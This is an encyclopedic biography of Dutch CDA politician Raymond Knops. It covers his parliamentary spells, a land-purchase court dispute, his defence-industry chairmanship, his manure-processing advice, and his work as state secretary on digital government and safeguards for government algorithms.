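# Raymond Knops: Dutch parliamentarian and State Secretary for the Interior

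## Who is Raymond Knops, and what has he done outside the cabinet?

Raymond Knops (born 10 November 1971 in Hegelsom, Limburg) is a Dutch politician and former air force officer. He belongs to the centre-right Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA). He sat in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, between 2005 and 2023, with interruptions. He served in prime minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet from October 2017 to January 2022. In April 2023 he became chair of the NIDV, the trade association of the Dutch defence and security industry, and he still held that post in May 2026.

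Knops entered parliament three times by filling a vacated seat. Dutch voters choose from party lists for the 150 seats in the Tweede Kamer. When a member resigns or joins the cabinet, the seat passes to the next available candidate on the same list, without a by-election. Cabinet members cannot keep a seat in parliament, except while a cabinet that has resigned stays on until its successor takes over.

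Knops's main government post was state secretary, a junior member of the government who runs part of a ministry's portfolio and answers to parliament for it. Dutch ministers and state secretaries set out policy in formal letters to parliament, often signed by several of them. A joint letter binds the whole cabinet, and outsiders can rarely tell which signatory wanted which sentence. Many of the policy texts from Knops's years in office are joint letters, so they are weaker evidence of his personal views than what he said in debates or wrote under his own name.

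### Officer and alderman

According to the Government of the Netherlands' *C.V. Raymond Knops*, Knops trained at the Royal Military Academy in Breda from 1990 to 1995 and then held officer posts in the defence ministry and the air force until 2000. He also studied public administration at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 1996 to 1999.

Knops's work in local politics overlapped with his military work. He won a seat on the council of his home municipality, Horst, in 1998 and became an alderman there in 1999. Aldermen and the mayor form the municipal executive, and each alderman runs a set of local departments. His first portfolio included agriculture, spatial planning, the environment and housing. From 2001, when the municipality became Horst aan de Maas, he concentrated on economic affairs, agribusiness and recreation. This part of Limburg has a lot of intensive livestock farming, which is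 somewhat relevant to a job he took two decades later.

He remained an alderman until 2005, but spent October 2004 to February 2005 in Iraq as an adviser on the staff of SFIR 5, a rotation of the Dutch force in the south of the country. He was a reserve lieutenant colonel at the time, and his field was civil-military cooperation (a force's dealings with the local authorities and population), according to Defence Tech Day, a conference in Eindhoven where he was a panellist in May 2026.

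### In and out of the Tweede Kamer

| Period | How it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2005 – 30 November 2006 | Took over the seat of Hubert Bruls, who became mayor of Venlo | Early general election |
| 1 March 2007 – 17 June 2010 | Moved up the CDA list after a new cabinet took office | General election |
| 7 September 2010 – 26 October 2017 | Took over the seat of Ab Klink, who resigned | Joined the cabinet |
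| 31 March 2021 – 2 February 2023 | Won a seat from fifth place on the CDA list | Left for the NIDV |

The Speaker reviewed this stop-start record in a farewell address, the Tweede Kamer's *Toespraak Voorzitter Afscheid Raymond Knops op 2 februari 2023* (2023), and attributed the first departure to the fall of the third Balkenende cabinet. This is slightly wrong, since it was the second Balkenende cabinet that collapsed in the summer of 2006, and the third was the caretaker that took the country to the election. The Speaker also recalled that Knops came back in 2007 as number 45 on the list, adding that those were the days. The CDA had won 41 seats in 2006, compared with 15 in 2021.

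The third spell was by far the longest, at just over seven years, and ended only because he joined the government. His parliamentary work up to 2017 was mainly on security and foreign policy. The government's CV lists the standing committees on foreign affairs, European affairs, defence, economic affairs and the interior, along with a place on the presidium, which manages the chamber's business. He also chaired the Defence and Security Committee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of the allies' national parliaments. The position was prestigious but gave him little authority, because the assembly can debate and make recommendations but has no power over the alliance or its budgets.

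Outside parliament, he sat on the boards of the Atlantic Commission, a Dutch organisation concerned with NATO and transatlantic relations, and *Onze Luchtmacht*, a magazine about the air force. Estonia awarded him the Order of the Cross of Terra Mariana in June 2018, some months after he moved to the interior ministry.

Knops was also the CDA's spokesman on foreign affairs at one point. His author page, *Raymond Knops*, at Clingendael Spectator, the magazine of the Dutch think tank Clingendael, lists one analysis he wrote in that role, with a title that translates as "CDA: realistic and driven by values". He wrote it as a party spokesman, so it sets out the party's line. In his last term, from 2021, he worked mainly on asylum policy and defence.

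Knops said goodbye to the Tweede Kamer in writing, in a message kept in its official record as *Afscheid van de heer Knops (CDA)* (2023). He thanked the chamber's staff, his CDA colleagues and his family, and ended with half a line from a song in Limburg dialect about waiting patiently for the day when all of Holland speaks it too.

### Dates of government office

Knops became state secretary for the interior and Kingdom relations on 26 October 2017, under minister Kajsa Ollongren of the social-liberal party D66. He was responsible for digital government, including the first safeguards for government algorithms, and for relations with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. From 1 November 2019 to 14 April 2020 he was acting minister while Ollongren was on medical leave. He then served as state secretary again until 10 January 2022, when Alexandra van Huffelen succeeded him. The cabinet resigned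 in January 2021, so for his last nine months in office he was both a caretaker state secretary and a member of parliament.

In 2017, and again during the formation of the next cabinet, there was speculation that Knops, a former officer, would become minister of defence. The second time, the post went to Ollongren. Knops, who had run the CDA's 2021 election campaign, would have liked to stay in government. "But that's how life goes sometimes," he said, according to *Raymond Knops leaves Parliament* in The Daily Herald, a Sint Maarten newspaper.

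### The dispute over a building plot

In May 2020, while Knops was state secretary, the national newspaper NRC and the regional paper De Limburger reported that he had gained tens of thousands of euros when he bought land for a house in Horst aan de Maas in 2010. Knops denied it and took both papers to court.

The purchase was part of a scheme called Ruimte voor Ruimte ("space for space"). The district court that first heard the case explained the scheme in its judgment (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2022). When livestock farmers quit, the scheme pays them to demolish their sheds. To recover the money, a company part-owned by the province buys small pieces of farmland, gets them rezoned for housing, and sells them back to the same owners at building-plot prices. Knops and his wife bought 3,500 square metres of farmland for €100,000. They sold 750 square metres to the company for €3,375 and agreed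 to buy it back for €171,750. The land registry measured the plot at 1,175 square metres in 2011.

The newspapers based their case on that difference and on the company's statement that buyers had to pay for at least 1,000 square metres. After a call from Knops, the company said that six other private buyers had also paid for less. Knops replied that he had followed all the rules and paid a market price. He asked Arjen Bregman, a professor of construction law, to review the file, and Bregman concluded that Knops had gained nothing. The price matched the company's own terms, a neighbour had paid less for a plot of the same size, and the zoning decision, not the registry's boundary, determined what Knops could build. The papers pointed out that Bregman was also a paid adviser to the province.

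The Daily Herald wrote in 2023 that the newspapers had been obliged to rectify their reporting, but the outcome changed on appeal. A letter to the municipal council, SP Horst aan de Maas' *Uitvoering Ruimte-voor-Ruimte-regeling in relatie tot de heer R. Knops* (2024), reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal found for the newspapers and held that the facts supported their accusations on every point. The letter comes from the local branch of the Socialist Party, a rival that was petitioning for an inquiry, and its choice of passages is partisan. But Knops's reaction, which the letter quotes, also indicates that the newspapers won. He maintained that nothing was wrong and objected that the court had let freedom of expression outweigh the right to be spared accusations, which he called a slippery slope. The council had rejected earlier requests for an inquiry after the municipal executive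 advised that there had been no irregularities.

### Chair of the defence industry's association

Knops presented the move to the NIDV as a return to defence and security, and said he would continue his mission with the same passion "in a different role". As a member of parliament, he had worked on defence in the chamber that approves the defence budget. About two months after leaving parliament, he was representing companies that depend on that budget. According to Defence Tech Day, the association has more than 350 member companies and organisations.

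As chair of the NIDV, a trade association, Knops speaks for its members' interests. When he calls for larger orders or longer contracts, he may well be right about what the armed forces need, but he is also seeking business for the sellers. His military and political background makes him a well-informed advocate, which is presumably why the industry wanted him.

At the Eindhoven conference, Knops shared the panel with the defence ministry's director of research and innovation, a representative of NATO's technology accelerator DIANA, and Roy Lindelauf, a professor of data science at the Netherlands Defence Academy who works on military uses of AI.

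In November 2026 the cabinet announced that it wanted to take a much more active role in Dutch defence companies to help them grow fast, according to Nieuws.nl's *Defensie met 1,6 miljard na klant ook partner van wapenindustrie* (2026). It is putting €1.6 billion into this over six years. The plan makes the defence ministry a partner of the arms industry as well as its customer, which suits the NIDV's members, whatever the association's role in the decision.

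### The manure assignment

In November 2024 the agriculture minister, Femke Wiersma, asked Knops, alongside his job at the NIDV, to find out how the country could process more manure and why permits for processing plants were so hard to get. The farming press adopted the title *mestverkenner*, or manure scout. Wiersma explained, as quoted in Pig Business' *Landbouwminister Wiersma zet voormalig minister aan het werk*, that farmers were seriously worried about the manure market and that the ministry wanted more manure turned into products such as fertiliser or gas.

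The worries arose because the Netherlands was losing its long-standing exemption from a European law that limits the animal manure farmers may spread to 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. Knops reported that this, together with other tightened rules, would cut the amount of manure that farmers could spread on Dutch land by about 18 percent. Farmers have to pay to get rid of the rest.

His example of a solution was a plant in Sint-Oedenrode that serves eighteen dairy farms. A lorry collects the manure every day, before much of the gas escapes in the barn. Bacteria turn part of it into biogas, and membranes then remove the carbon dioxide, which leaves enough gas for the grid to supply about a thousand households. A centrifuge splits the remainder into a thick part, which becomes fertiliser pellets, potting soil or building material, and a thin part. A strong air current drives the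 nitrogen out of the thin part, and an acid binds it into ammonium sulphate, which can replace artificial fertiliser. These later steps matter for the surplus because, as Knops conceded in his second report, making gas from manure without processing what is left does nothing to relieve the manure market.

He delivered his first advice on 29 January 2025. He found that the technology worked and investors were available, but permits could take so many years that some applicants gave up. There was no national guidance for large plants. One province steered them towards business estates while another kept them off such estates, and officials often lacked the expertise to judge an application. Knops wrote to the minister that "the time of holding on to the old is over". He wanted central government to take charge, send in teams of experts, and keep in reserve its legal power to instruct provinces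 that did not act.

The advice also came with an estimate that manure processing could lower total Dutch nitrogen emissions by 8 percent and agricultural emissions by 12 percent. These figures are best read as upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the national herd shrinks by 23 percent and that 194 medium-sized and 21 very large plants process 33.8 million of the 74.7 million cubic metres of manure produced each year, including all pig manure. In 2022 the country digested about 5 percent of its manure.

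Knops named three conditions for this to work. The law would have to require gas suppliers to blend in green gas, from 1 January 2026 at the latest. The European Union would have to approve the use of Renure, fertilisers made from nitrogen recovered from manure, on top of the 170-kilogram limit. And the government would have to find a way around a ruling of 18 December 2024 by the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Until then, a business could offset new nitrogen emissions against those it already had permission for, without needing a nature permit. The court ended that practice, which made new plants legally difficult to approve and in some cases impossible.

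For his second report, of 25 August 2025, he spoke to the responsible politicians in all twelve provinces. Most were willing to work towards an agreement with central government on faster permits, provided that the law stayed stable. The provinces also sent him data, but each had counted in its own way, and there was no central register of plants. Drenthe had issued 76 permits for small installations that were not yet running, and Gelderland had an estimated 58 permits but only 11 working plants. Existing plants across the country used only 74 percent of their capacity. Slow permits were evidently not the whole problem, so Knops changed his advice. He now recommended filling the existing plants first, then expanding those with room left in their permits, and only then looking for new projects. Wiersma passed the report to parliament on 16 September, in the Ministerie van LVVN's *Mestbeleid*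 (2025).

By then he also had a related job as envoy for manure exports, to which Wiersma had appointed him in March 2025. He led trade missions to eastern France in July and to western Poland and eastern Germany in October. The minister reported on them in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). The French trip went best, and a large cooperative from the region came to inspect Dutch plants in November. Polish farmers saw the manure's value for their soil but would buy only if the price was right. Knops said openly that some buyers remembered digested manure with bits of metal and plastic in it, and earlier cases of fraud.

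His advice has had partial results. Directoraat-generaal Agro, the ministry's agriculture directorate, took up his export advice in the same file as a parliamentary motion calling for agreements with provinces and municipalities on permits. Of his three conditions, the blending duty was set to start on 1 January 2027, a year later than he had asked. The EU changed its rules to admit Renure, but the court ruling was still blocking new plants when he wrote his second report. In January 2025 he had wanted the government to start negotiating an agreement with the provinces at once, but by the second report the agreement was a target for March 2026. In 2026 the agriculture minister had about €160 million available up to 2030 for manure processing, digestion and cleaner spreading, and planned to open a subsidy for small Renure plants by early 2027.

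## What did Knops do as the state secretary for digital government?

Knops had worked on defence and foreign policy before he joined the interior ministry, and most of his new portfolio had little to do with either. Ollongren set out his tasks in a decree, the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2017), and backdated it to his first day in office. Besides Kingdom relations, he was responsible for "information society and government", identity, central government's buildings and internal operations, red tape for citizens, cross-border cooperation and the nobility. He had to stay within policy set by the minister.

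When the cabinet took office, the Dutch IT magazine Computable listed Knops's digital responsibilities. They included the population register (BRP) and a struggling project for electronic identification. He also became responsible for Logius, the agency behind DigiD (the login for public services) and MijnOverheid (a portal where people receive official post and look up their data), and for the Bureau ICT-toetsing (BIT), which reviewed government ICT projects. Ollongren kept open data and open government. Mona Keijzer, state secretary for economic affairs, was responsible for telecoms and the digital economy, and the justice minister for protecting systems against attack.

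Computable also wrote that Knops would run government-wide ICT, but he was not responsible for all of it at first. He told the Tweede Kamer that the minister had coordinated ICT within central government until April 2020, when Knops took over the task.

### NL DIGIbeter

Knops presented his main programme, NL DIGIbeter, on 13 July 2018. The name is a pun on *digibeet*, a Dutch word for someone hopeless with computers. In his covering letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2018), he argued that technology could make contact with the government safer, faster and cheaper, but that it also raised questions about fundamental rights and left some people behind. He wrote that citizens should be able to see who used their data, correct it, and decide who else could have it. He signed the letter alone, but the agenda came from long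 consultations with other ministries, municipalities, agencies and companies, so it is weak evidence of his personal views.

The agenda, the Ministerie van BZK's *NL DIGIbeter*, is a long list of actions. People would get a legal right to send the government digitally anything they could already send on paper, and to receive a digital confirmation. They would be able to authorise someone else to handle their affairs online. DigiD would become more secure, and at least one private login would be available alongside it. The money came from the participants' ordinary budgets and an investment item in the interior ministry's budget. The Netherlands already had 13.5 million active DigiD accounts, but it ranked only ninth in the European Union for digital services around major life events.

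Knops updated the agenda every year. In 2019 he told the Tweede Kamer that he wanted results people would notice, citing as an example the app for reading official post, which had more than 2.2 million users and an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 (Tweede Kamer, 2019). A year later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2020), he reported "with due pride" that the digital infrastructure had stayed stable when the pandemic suddenly moved much of daily life online.

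That was a real achievement, but much of the rest of the 2020 letter is about small trials, such as a chatbot in the municipality of Dongen. The broader figures were mixed. In a large 2019 survey, just over 60 percent of respondents were satisfied with government services and 25 percent were dissatisfied. Public bodies also often failed to ask for all the relevant open standards, which let different systems exchange data. They asked for at least one in 89 percent of the tenders examined, but for all of them in only 6 percent.

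### People who stay offline

Digital inclusion was the part of the job Knops talked about most readily. In a December 2018 letter, he told the Tweede Kamer (2018) that around 2.5 million people in the Netherlands struggled to use a computer, smartphone or tablet, and that 1.2 million had never used the internet. He set four goals: easier services, help with going digital, explanation of the consequences, and cooperation with companies and other organisations. He also wanted to legally require public bodies to help people who got stuck, according to the English version published by NL Digital Government.

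He gave his reasons at greatest length on 10 September 2019, in a plenary debate about an unsolicited advisory report on digitalisation from the Council of State. In the debate, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de Raad van State over de digitalisering van de overheid*, Knops started from the principle that the government serves citizens and not the other way round. He said digital systems come to work against people because agencies, wanting to treat everyone equally, build models that leave almost no room for exceptions, so a person whose situation does not fit has no way out. He concluded that there must always be a *noodklep*, a safety valve, so that people "never get mangled in a system".

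For some people the valve could be a simpler website with a person to turn to when they got stuck, while others would have to have paper. Knops accepted that some people would always be unable or unwilling to go online, and said the government had to offer them an alternative. His example of a system without a valve was the benefits department of the tax authority, where automated calculations sometimes produced "very odd, unintended outcomes". Sixteen months later, the scandal over that department's treatment of parents brought down the cabinet.

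The practical side of the policy was a network of help desks in public libraries, where people could ask about matters such as rent benefit, unemployment benefit and state pensions. Knops opened the first in Venlo in July 2019 and planned 135. He aimed to open 60 more in 2020 as a step towards national coverage. There was also a telephone helpline.

Frank Futselaar of the Socialist Party made the most damaging objection. He read out a letter from the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits, to people who wanted to keep receiving their post on paper. The agency would allow this only in rare cases, for people who could not use a computer even with help from those around them or after a course. Futselaar called this humiliating. He argued that a right to use paper meant little if an agency did everything it could to stop people from using it. He added that the old and the poorly literate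 were not the only people who wanted human contact. The student finance agency, DUO, had cut back its telephone service when it went digital, and every summer young and often highly educated people waited a long time to speak to someone about their loans.

Knops agreed that the letter sounded "rather commanding" and offered to take it up with his colleagues, since the UWV was not his responsibility. His more general answer was a bill he had sent to parliament that July. It gave people the right to deal with the government digitally, kept their right to use paper, and obliged public bodies to offer suitable support.

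Futselaar then tabled a motion demanding that every public body offer easily accessible human contact and a non-digital alternative. Knops called it "extremely sympathetic" but advised against it, because his bill let each body decide how to provide support. This did not answer the objection, since the UWV letter was an example of what an agency may do when it decides for itself. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport van de Raad van State over de digitalisering* (2019), the motion passed two weeks later with no party voting against it. By June 2020 Knops wrote that the cabinet endorsed the motion, although the measures he listed were still mainly the change in the law, the help desks and digital skills courses.

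Jan Middendorp of the liberal VVD asked why people could receive messages on MijnOverheid but not answer them. Knops said that he was improving the portal step by step and could not simply promise a reply function. Middendorp's motion asked only for a study. Knops left the decision to the chamber, which also passed this motion.

### Control over personal data

The government holds information about each resident in many separate registers. A person who needs to prove something to a landlord, for instance, has to collect the evidence and hand it over, and an error in one register can cause trouble in several others. In an October 2018 speech, reproduced in Logius' *Internationaal seminar digitale inclusie en toegankelijkheid* (2018), Knops said he had talked with the Finns about the management and ownership of data, and with the Estonians about the right to inspect and correct it.

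His policy letter Regie op Gegevens ("control over data") followed on 11 July 2019. Its main new idea was that people should be able to share data held by the government with outside organisations. The ministry was preparing a trial with housing associations, which let homes to people on lower incomes and must check applicants' incomes. With the applicant's consent, the association would receive certified income data directly from the tax authority's register through MijnOverheid.

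Harry van der Molen, a member of Knops's own party, thought the letter did not go far enough. He wanted the Civil Code to make people the owners of their personal data. Knops found the idea appealing but unworkable, because citizens do not manage the registers and so cannot have full say over what is in them. He thought it more useful to talk about specific rights, above all the right to have mistakes corrected. This seems right for government registers, since people cannot be free to withdraw their income data from the tax authority, and Van der Molen accepted that the state needs the data. Knops promised a written answer on the Civil Code.

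Van der Molen had the stronger case on correcting mistakes, however. He described a woman who could not get childcare benefit because one system recorded her husband as living in a care home, while another agency considered him able to look after the children. She had to sort it out herself. The Court of Audit, which independently audits central government, had recommended years earlier that someone should have the power to step in. Van der Molen and Middendorp proposed a central desk with the authority to get such errors fixed.

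Knops was willing to study whether different agencies' existing problem-solving teams could work as one, but he said he could not meet the request for a central desk and advised against the motion. The motion passed with no party against. His agenda had promised in 2018 that the government would quickly repair the consequences of incorrect data, so members of parliament were largely asking him to say who would do it.

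The policy had modest results while he was in charge. In his 2020 progress report, he mentioned further development of MijnOverheid, reuse of data from the registers, and rules for sharing data in sectors such as health care. The idea that people can choose to share their official data has since become part of a European plan for a digital wallet, which the Dutch government expects to put into law in 2028 at the earliest.

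### The Digital Government Act

The government submitted the Digital Government Act (*Wet digitale overheid*) to parliament on 19 July 2018, six days after Knops presented NL DIGIbeter. The act was meant to give the government's shared digital systems a legal basis, make open standards compulsory where necessary, and make logins more secure. Each public body would have to assess how sensitive a service was and require a login with a matching level of reliability. The government would also approve private logins, which public bodies would then have to accept alongside DigiD.

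As acting minister, Knops defended the bill in the Tweede Kamer in February 2020. It passed on 18 February with the votes of the four coalition parties, DENK, the SGP and one independent member, according to an overview by the Eerste Kamer (2020). The parties of the left voted against, as did 50PLUS, the PVV and Forum for Democracy. Members also adopted an amendment by Middendorp and D66's Kees Verhoeven on online identity.

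The bill then stalled in the Eerste Kamer, the senate, where the coalition had no majority. Letting companies supply logins is risky because they can learn which services a person uses and when. The senate cannot amend bills, so the cabinet agreed to fix this one with a second bill. Computable reported that the second bill would ban trade in the data and add to the law the principles of privacy by design (building privacy protection into a system from the start) and open source (software whose code anyone can inspect).

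The concession on open source was only partial. Senators from GreenLeft and Labour asked why open source was just a factor to weigh when approving a login, not a condition. The government replied that it had looked into a strict requirement, but that moving too fast could disrupt the logins people used (Eerste Kamer, 2021).

The second bill reached the Tweede Kamer on 22 June 2021, while Knops was still in office, but he had left by the time the chamber passed it on 7 June 2022. The senate approved both bills on 21 March 2023. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Wet digitale overheid* (2023) records GreenLeft and Labour voting in favour. Their members in the Tweede Kamer had opposed the original bill, so the changes had evidently won them over. The Socialist Party and the PVV supported the changes but still voted against the act.

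Alexandra van Huffelen, Knops's successor, brought part of the act into force on 1 July 2023 but left the articles on private logins for later. According to the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 26 april 2023 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip* (2023), from that date public bodies had to classify their digital services by how reliable a login they required, and the minister had a legal duty to keep the shared systems running.

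The choice of login that Knops announced in 2018 was still not available in April 2026, when the government sent parliament an evaluation of the act with the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken* (2026). The researchers judged the act adequate as a framework and found that it had made public bodies more aware of security. But the act had not yet had its intended effect, because the technical system for admitting new logins was not ready. There was also no facility for legal representatives, such as guardians, and the most secure version of DigiD was not widely available. The government expected to start approving private logins in June 2027 and to make public bodies accept them from the end of that year, more than nine years after Knops's announcement.

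### The population register

The BRP holds the names, addresses and family ties that the rest of the government relies on. Knops inherited it in a bad state. In the summer of 2017 the previous interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, had stopped the long-running programme to replace the register's ageing software. Keijzer, then a member of parliament, had also pressed for publication of the code that the programme had produced, and Plasterk gave in only at the end of his term.

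Knops dealt with the code first. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2018) lists his letter of 29 March 2018 about publishing more of it and about a study of whether the register could cope with future demands. He sent parliament his plan for the next stage on 10 July. In NL DIGIbeter, published three days later, the government promised to start adapting the register in 2019 and to modernise its shared systems in "small, logical and controlled steps".

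This was much less ambitious than replacing everything at once, and probably sensible after the earlier programme failed. One early change allowed parents to have a stillborn child entered in the register, which mattered a great deal to them. Knops told the Tweede Kamer in July 2018 that he was also examining whether giving people more control over their data would require further changes to the BRP.

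### The ICT review office

Parliament had wanted the BIT because government ICT projects kept running late and over budget. The office's legal basis was a temporary decree of July 2015, and the ministries were supposed to be able to manage without it after five years. The BIT was part of the interior ministry, and its critical reports on other ministers' projects went out under Knops's name. He told the Tweede Kamer that he had sent colleagues many letters that did not make them happy.

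The BIT was in difficulty for much of his term. In June 2018 he informed parliament of temporary measures at the office. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale Overheid* (2019) lists motions that members tabled the following May on its legal basis and independence. Shortly before the debate of September 2019, NRC reported that ministers and senior officials were trying to obstruct the office and limit its power. Verhoeven told the chamber that the BIT faced systematic obstruction, and that things such as a lower salary for its director and a shortened term should not happen.

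Knops replied that he supported the office and considered it indispensable as long as ICT projects fell short. He said that no official in his ministry had worked against it and that he had never changed "a full stop or a comma" in its advice. He attributed its troubles to departures and the difficulty of recruiting good ICT staff. He acknowledged intervening once, when he asked whether the research for an evaluation of the office was representative enough before the evaluation went to parliament, but said he had not done so to improve the conclusions.

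Verhoeven accepted Knops's word about his own officials but pointed out that Knops had narrowed the question, since the newspaper had described a culture across the ministries. Knops answered that he could not stop people from being displeased by a bad report. He was right, but that displeasure also made the office's position important, because a reviewer that sits inside a ministry and depends on a temporary decree is easy to weaken without changing its reports.

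Van der Molen wanted to make the office permanent, while Verhoeven suggested extending it initially by another five years. Knops had already extended it temporarily and promised a letter with options. An independent advisory council, the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, took over the office's work at the start of 2021, while Knops was still state secretary.

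## What safeguards did Knops propose for government algorithms, and what became of them?

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question. Dutch public bodies use them to decide who gets rent benefit, to find the addresses for traffic fines and to estimate which welfare claims might be wrong. Many are simple decision trees that apply legal rules, while others make predictions from earlier cases.

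*Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), the first study of government algorithms by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), describes how they can harm citizens. Officials may be unable to explain how a decision was made. The data or the programmer's choices may contain prejudices that lead to discrimination, and a system that learns from data may pick up a pattern nobody intended. An outside supplier that owns the software may hide its workings from the government as well.

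The childcare benefits scandal made safeguards for government algorithms politically urgent. The tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums, which drove many into debt. One of its risk models used nationality to help select applications for checking. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

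By then the cabinet had been working on algorithm policy for more than a year. Ollongren coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights, Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, led the legal work, and Keijzer dealt with business. Knops was involved because he ran digital government, and none of the main policy letters was his alone.

### Voluntary rules first

On 8 October 2019 the cabinet sent parliament three letters about AI. One was a general action plan, and another, from Dekker, contained guidelines for public bodies that analyse data with algorithms. Ollongren sent the third, on AI, public values and human rights, also on behalf of Knops and three other cabinet members (Tweede Kamer, 2019). "Public values" is the Dutch policy term for what government technology must respect, such as privacy, non-discrimination, autonomy and human dignity.

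Ollongren matched each value with its main risks. For example, biased data could lead to discrimination, and an opaque algorithm could make it harder for people to stand up for their rights. She thought the prevailing ideas about "human-centred AI" were too abstract for the people who build systems, so her ministry would turn human rights into design principles, starting with non-discrimination. It would also set up a platform where public bodies could share knowledge.

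She did not propose binding controls because, she wrote, it was too early to judge whether instruments such as standards and audits were effective or desirable. This was defensible in 2019, when few of these instruments had a track record, but it meant that public bodies could go on using their algorithms while the cabinet studied how to control them. Knops's one specific task, shared with Dekker, was to find out whether the existing supervisors were equipped to deal with algorithms and whether there were gaps in oversight.

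On 20 April 2020, Dekker, Knops and Keijzer replied to a paper by the VVD's Middendorp, who wanted more human control of algorithms and a task force to work out how to supervise them. They told the Tweede Kamer (2020) that they agreed with much of this. But they followed the advice of consultants hired by the interior ministry and decided against a separate supervisor for algorithms, at least for now. They argued that it would overlap with existing supervisors, especially the data protection authority, and that there were no legal gaps serious enough to justify it.

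Members of parliament had also asked for a duty to report algorithms with far-reaching effects. The three instead offered an impact assessment, in which a public body would go through an algorithm's risks. The cabinet could link this to consulting the supervisor beforehand and possibly to a duty to publish. In June 2021 the cabinet described the assessment as a voluntary aid and mentioned neither link.

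The three had a stronger case for rejecting Middendorp's idea that people should be able to state once, for all organisations, which algorithms they would allow. European data protection law requires consent to be informed and given for a specific purpose, and a blanket setting cannot meet those conditions. Public bodies also often need data for a public task, in which case they can process it without consent.

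The task force became a project group of civil servants. In a letter of 15 October 2020 to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the same three signatories argued that there were already enough consultative bodies and advisers, but that a shared list of open questions was missing. To prevent incidents with algorithms, they planned to sharpen and evaluate the guidelines, weigh costs and benefits, and only then consider making parts of the guidelines compulsory. They expected the impact assessment in the first quarter of 2021.

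### Knops's own views

Knops himself said fairly little about algorithms. In a committee debate on 10 December 2020, he said that the government was catching up on a subject that had perhaps received too little attention a few years earlier. He then left nearly all the questions about algorithms to Dekker.

He was more forthcoming about smart cities, where municipalities use sensors and data to manage things like traffic and crowds. Verhoeven feared that such cities were filling up with systems that endangered people's freedom. Knops answered that he strongly favoured experiments, as long as they were controlled, with agreements about who did what and reports on the results. He said authorities had to be open about what happened to the data, any bias and any unforeseen side effects. He did not think a technique was desirable just because it was possible, but he also said that experimenters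 must sometimes dare to run up against the limits, because otherwise they would not use all the room they had.

This view is coherent, but it depends heavily on openness, and the government could not offer much. In the same debate, Van der Molen asked which departments used algorithms and how. Dekker admitted that nobody had collected this information. He did not believe in compiling an enormous list, because almost any decision tree counts as an algorithm, and he preferred principles such as the duty to explain a decision to the person affected. Van der Molen objected that having principles on paper was not the same as accounting for what the government did.

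Dekker, not Knops, also defended the decision not to create a separate supervisor. Verhoeven recalled a hearing at which four of the six supervisors present each claimed to be the one responsible for algorithms. Dekker saw no added value in a new body "for the time being", but said this might change.

Twelve days later Knops replied to a draft of the Court of Audit's study. He signed the letter (Ministerie van BZK, 2020) alone but also wrote on behalf of his colleagues. He welcomed the more reassuring conclusions that the auditors had been able to inspect the algorithms, that officials remained involved when complex algorithms supported decisions, and that fully automatic decisions occurred only in simple administrative steps with no effect on citizens.

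His main objection was that the auditors had generalised from tests of three algorithms, which was unfair to good examples elsewhere in government. Three is a small sample, but the conclusions he welcomed rested largely on the ministries' own reports about themselves, and almost all the ministries told the Algemene Rekenkamer that they had no good central overview of their algorithms.

Knops called the auditors' six recommendations useful, but he mostly replied by describing work already under way, and he repeatedly warned about the administrative burden and the autonomy of departments and agencies. One recommendation was to give citizens insight into algorithms and tell them where to go with questions. Knops pointed to the guidelines, the planned impact assessment and existing laws, but he did not say where people could go. He also asked for a closer look at how much room departments should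 have to experiment, which was consistent with what he had told the committee.

### The agenda of June 2021

In the debate on the benefits scandal, MPs made more specific demands. Jesse Klaver, the leader of GreenLeft, tabled a motion for an algorithm register, a public list where anyone, including outside experts, could look for algorithms that might discriminate. Farid Azarkan of DENK asked for a statutory framework for AI and, in another motion, for a committee to test the government's guidelines.

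Ollongren, Dekker, Knops and Keijzer replied on 10 June 2021 with an agenda of eight actions, in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021). They started from the position that algorithms were already subject to human rights treaties, the constitution, administrative law, the Civil Code, equal treatment law and data protection law.

This is correct, but the four conceded that many of these laws consist of open norms, so organisations cannot be sure what the laws require of an algorithm in practice. The tax authority had been subject to the same kinds of law when it wronged the parents. The cabinet therefore wanted to make the rules clearer itself instead of waiting for the courts.

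Two of the actions dealt with gaps in Dutch law. An organisation may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, but data protection law generally forbids it to use such sensitive data. The cabinet promised a legal basis for using this data under strict conditions. It also ordered a study of what still counts as personal data now that new techniques can trace anonymous data back to individuals. It would also publish a proposal for possible further legal safeguards, such as duties to inform the public about data analysis and to explain how an algorithm works.

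That proposal depended on the AI law that the European Commission had proposed on 21 April 2021, since the cabinet would adopt the European safeguards where they were sufficient. This was sensible because European law takes precedence over national law, but it gave the cabinet a reason to wait. Azarkan, who had asked for a framework, received only a description of the process that might lead to one.

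The guidelines remained voluntary. The cabinet would promote them more actively, keep revising them, and set up the committee that Azarkan wanted, with legal and ethical experts.

Parliament had passed a motion for Klaver's algorithm register, but the cabinet planned a trial instead. It would first look at what Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam had learned from their own registers, and then test "a concrete transparency instrument, such as an algorithm register". This wording allowed the cabinet to choose a different instrument.

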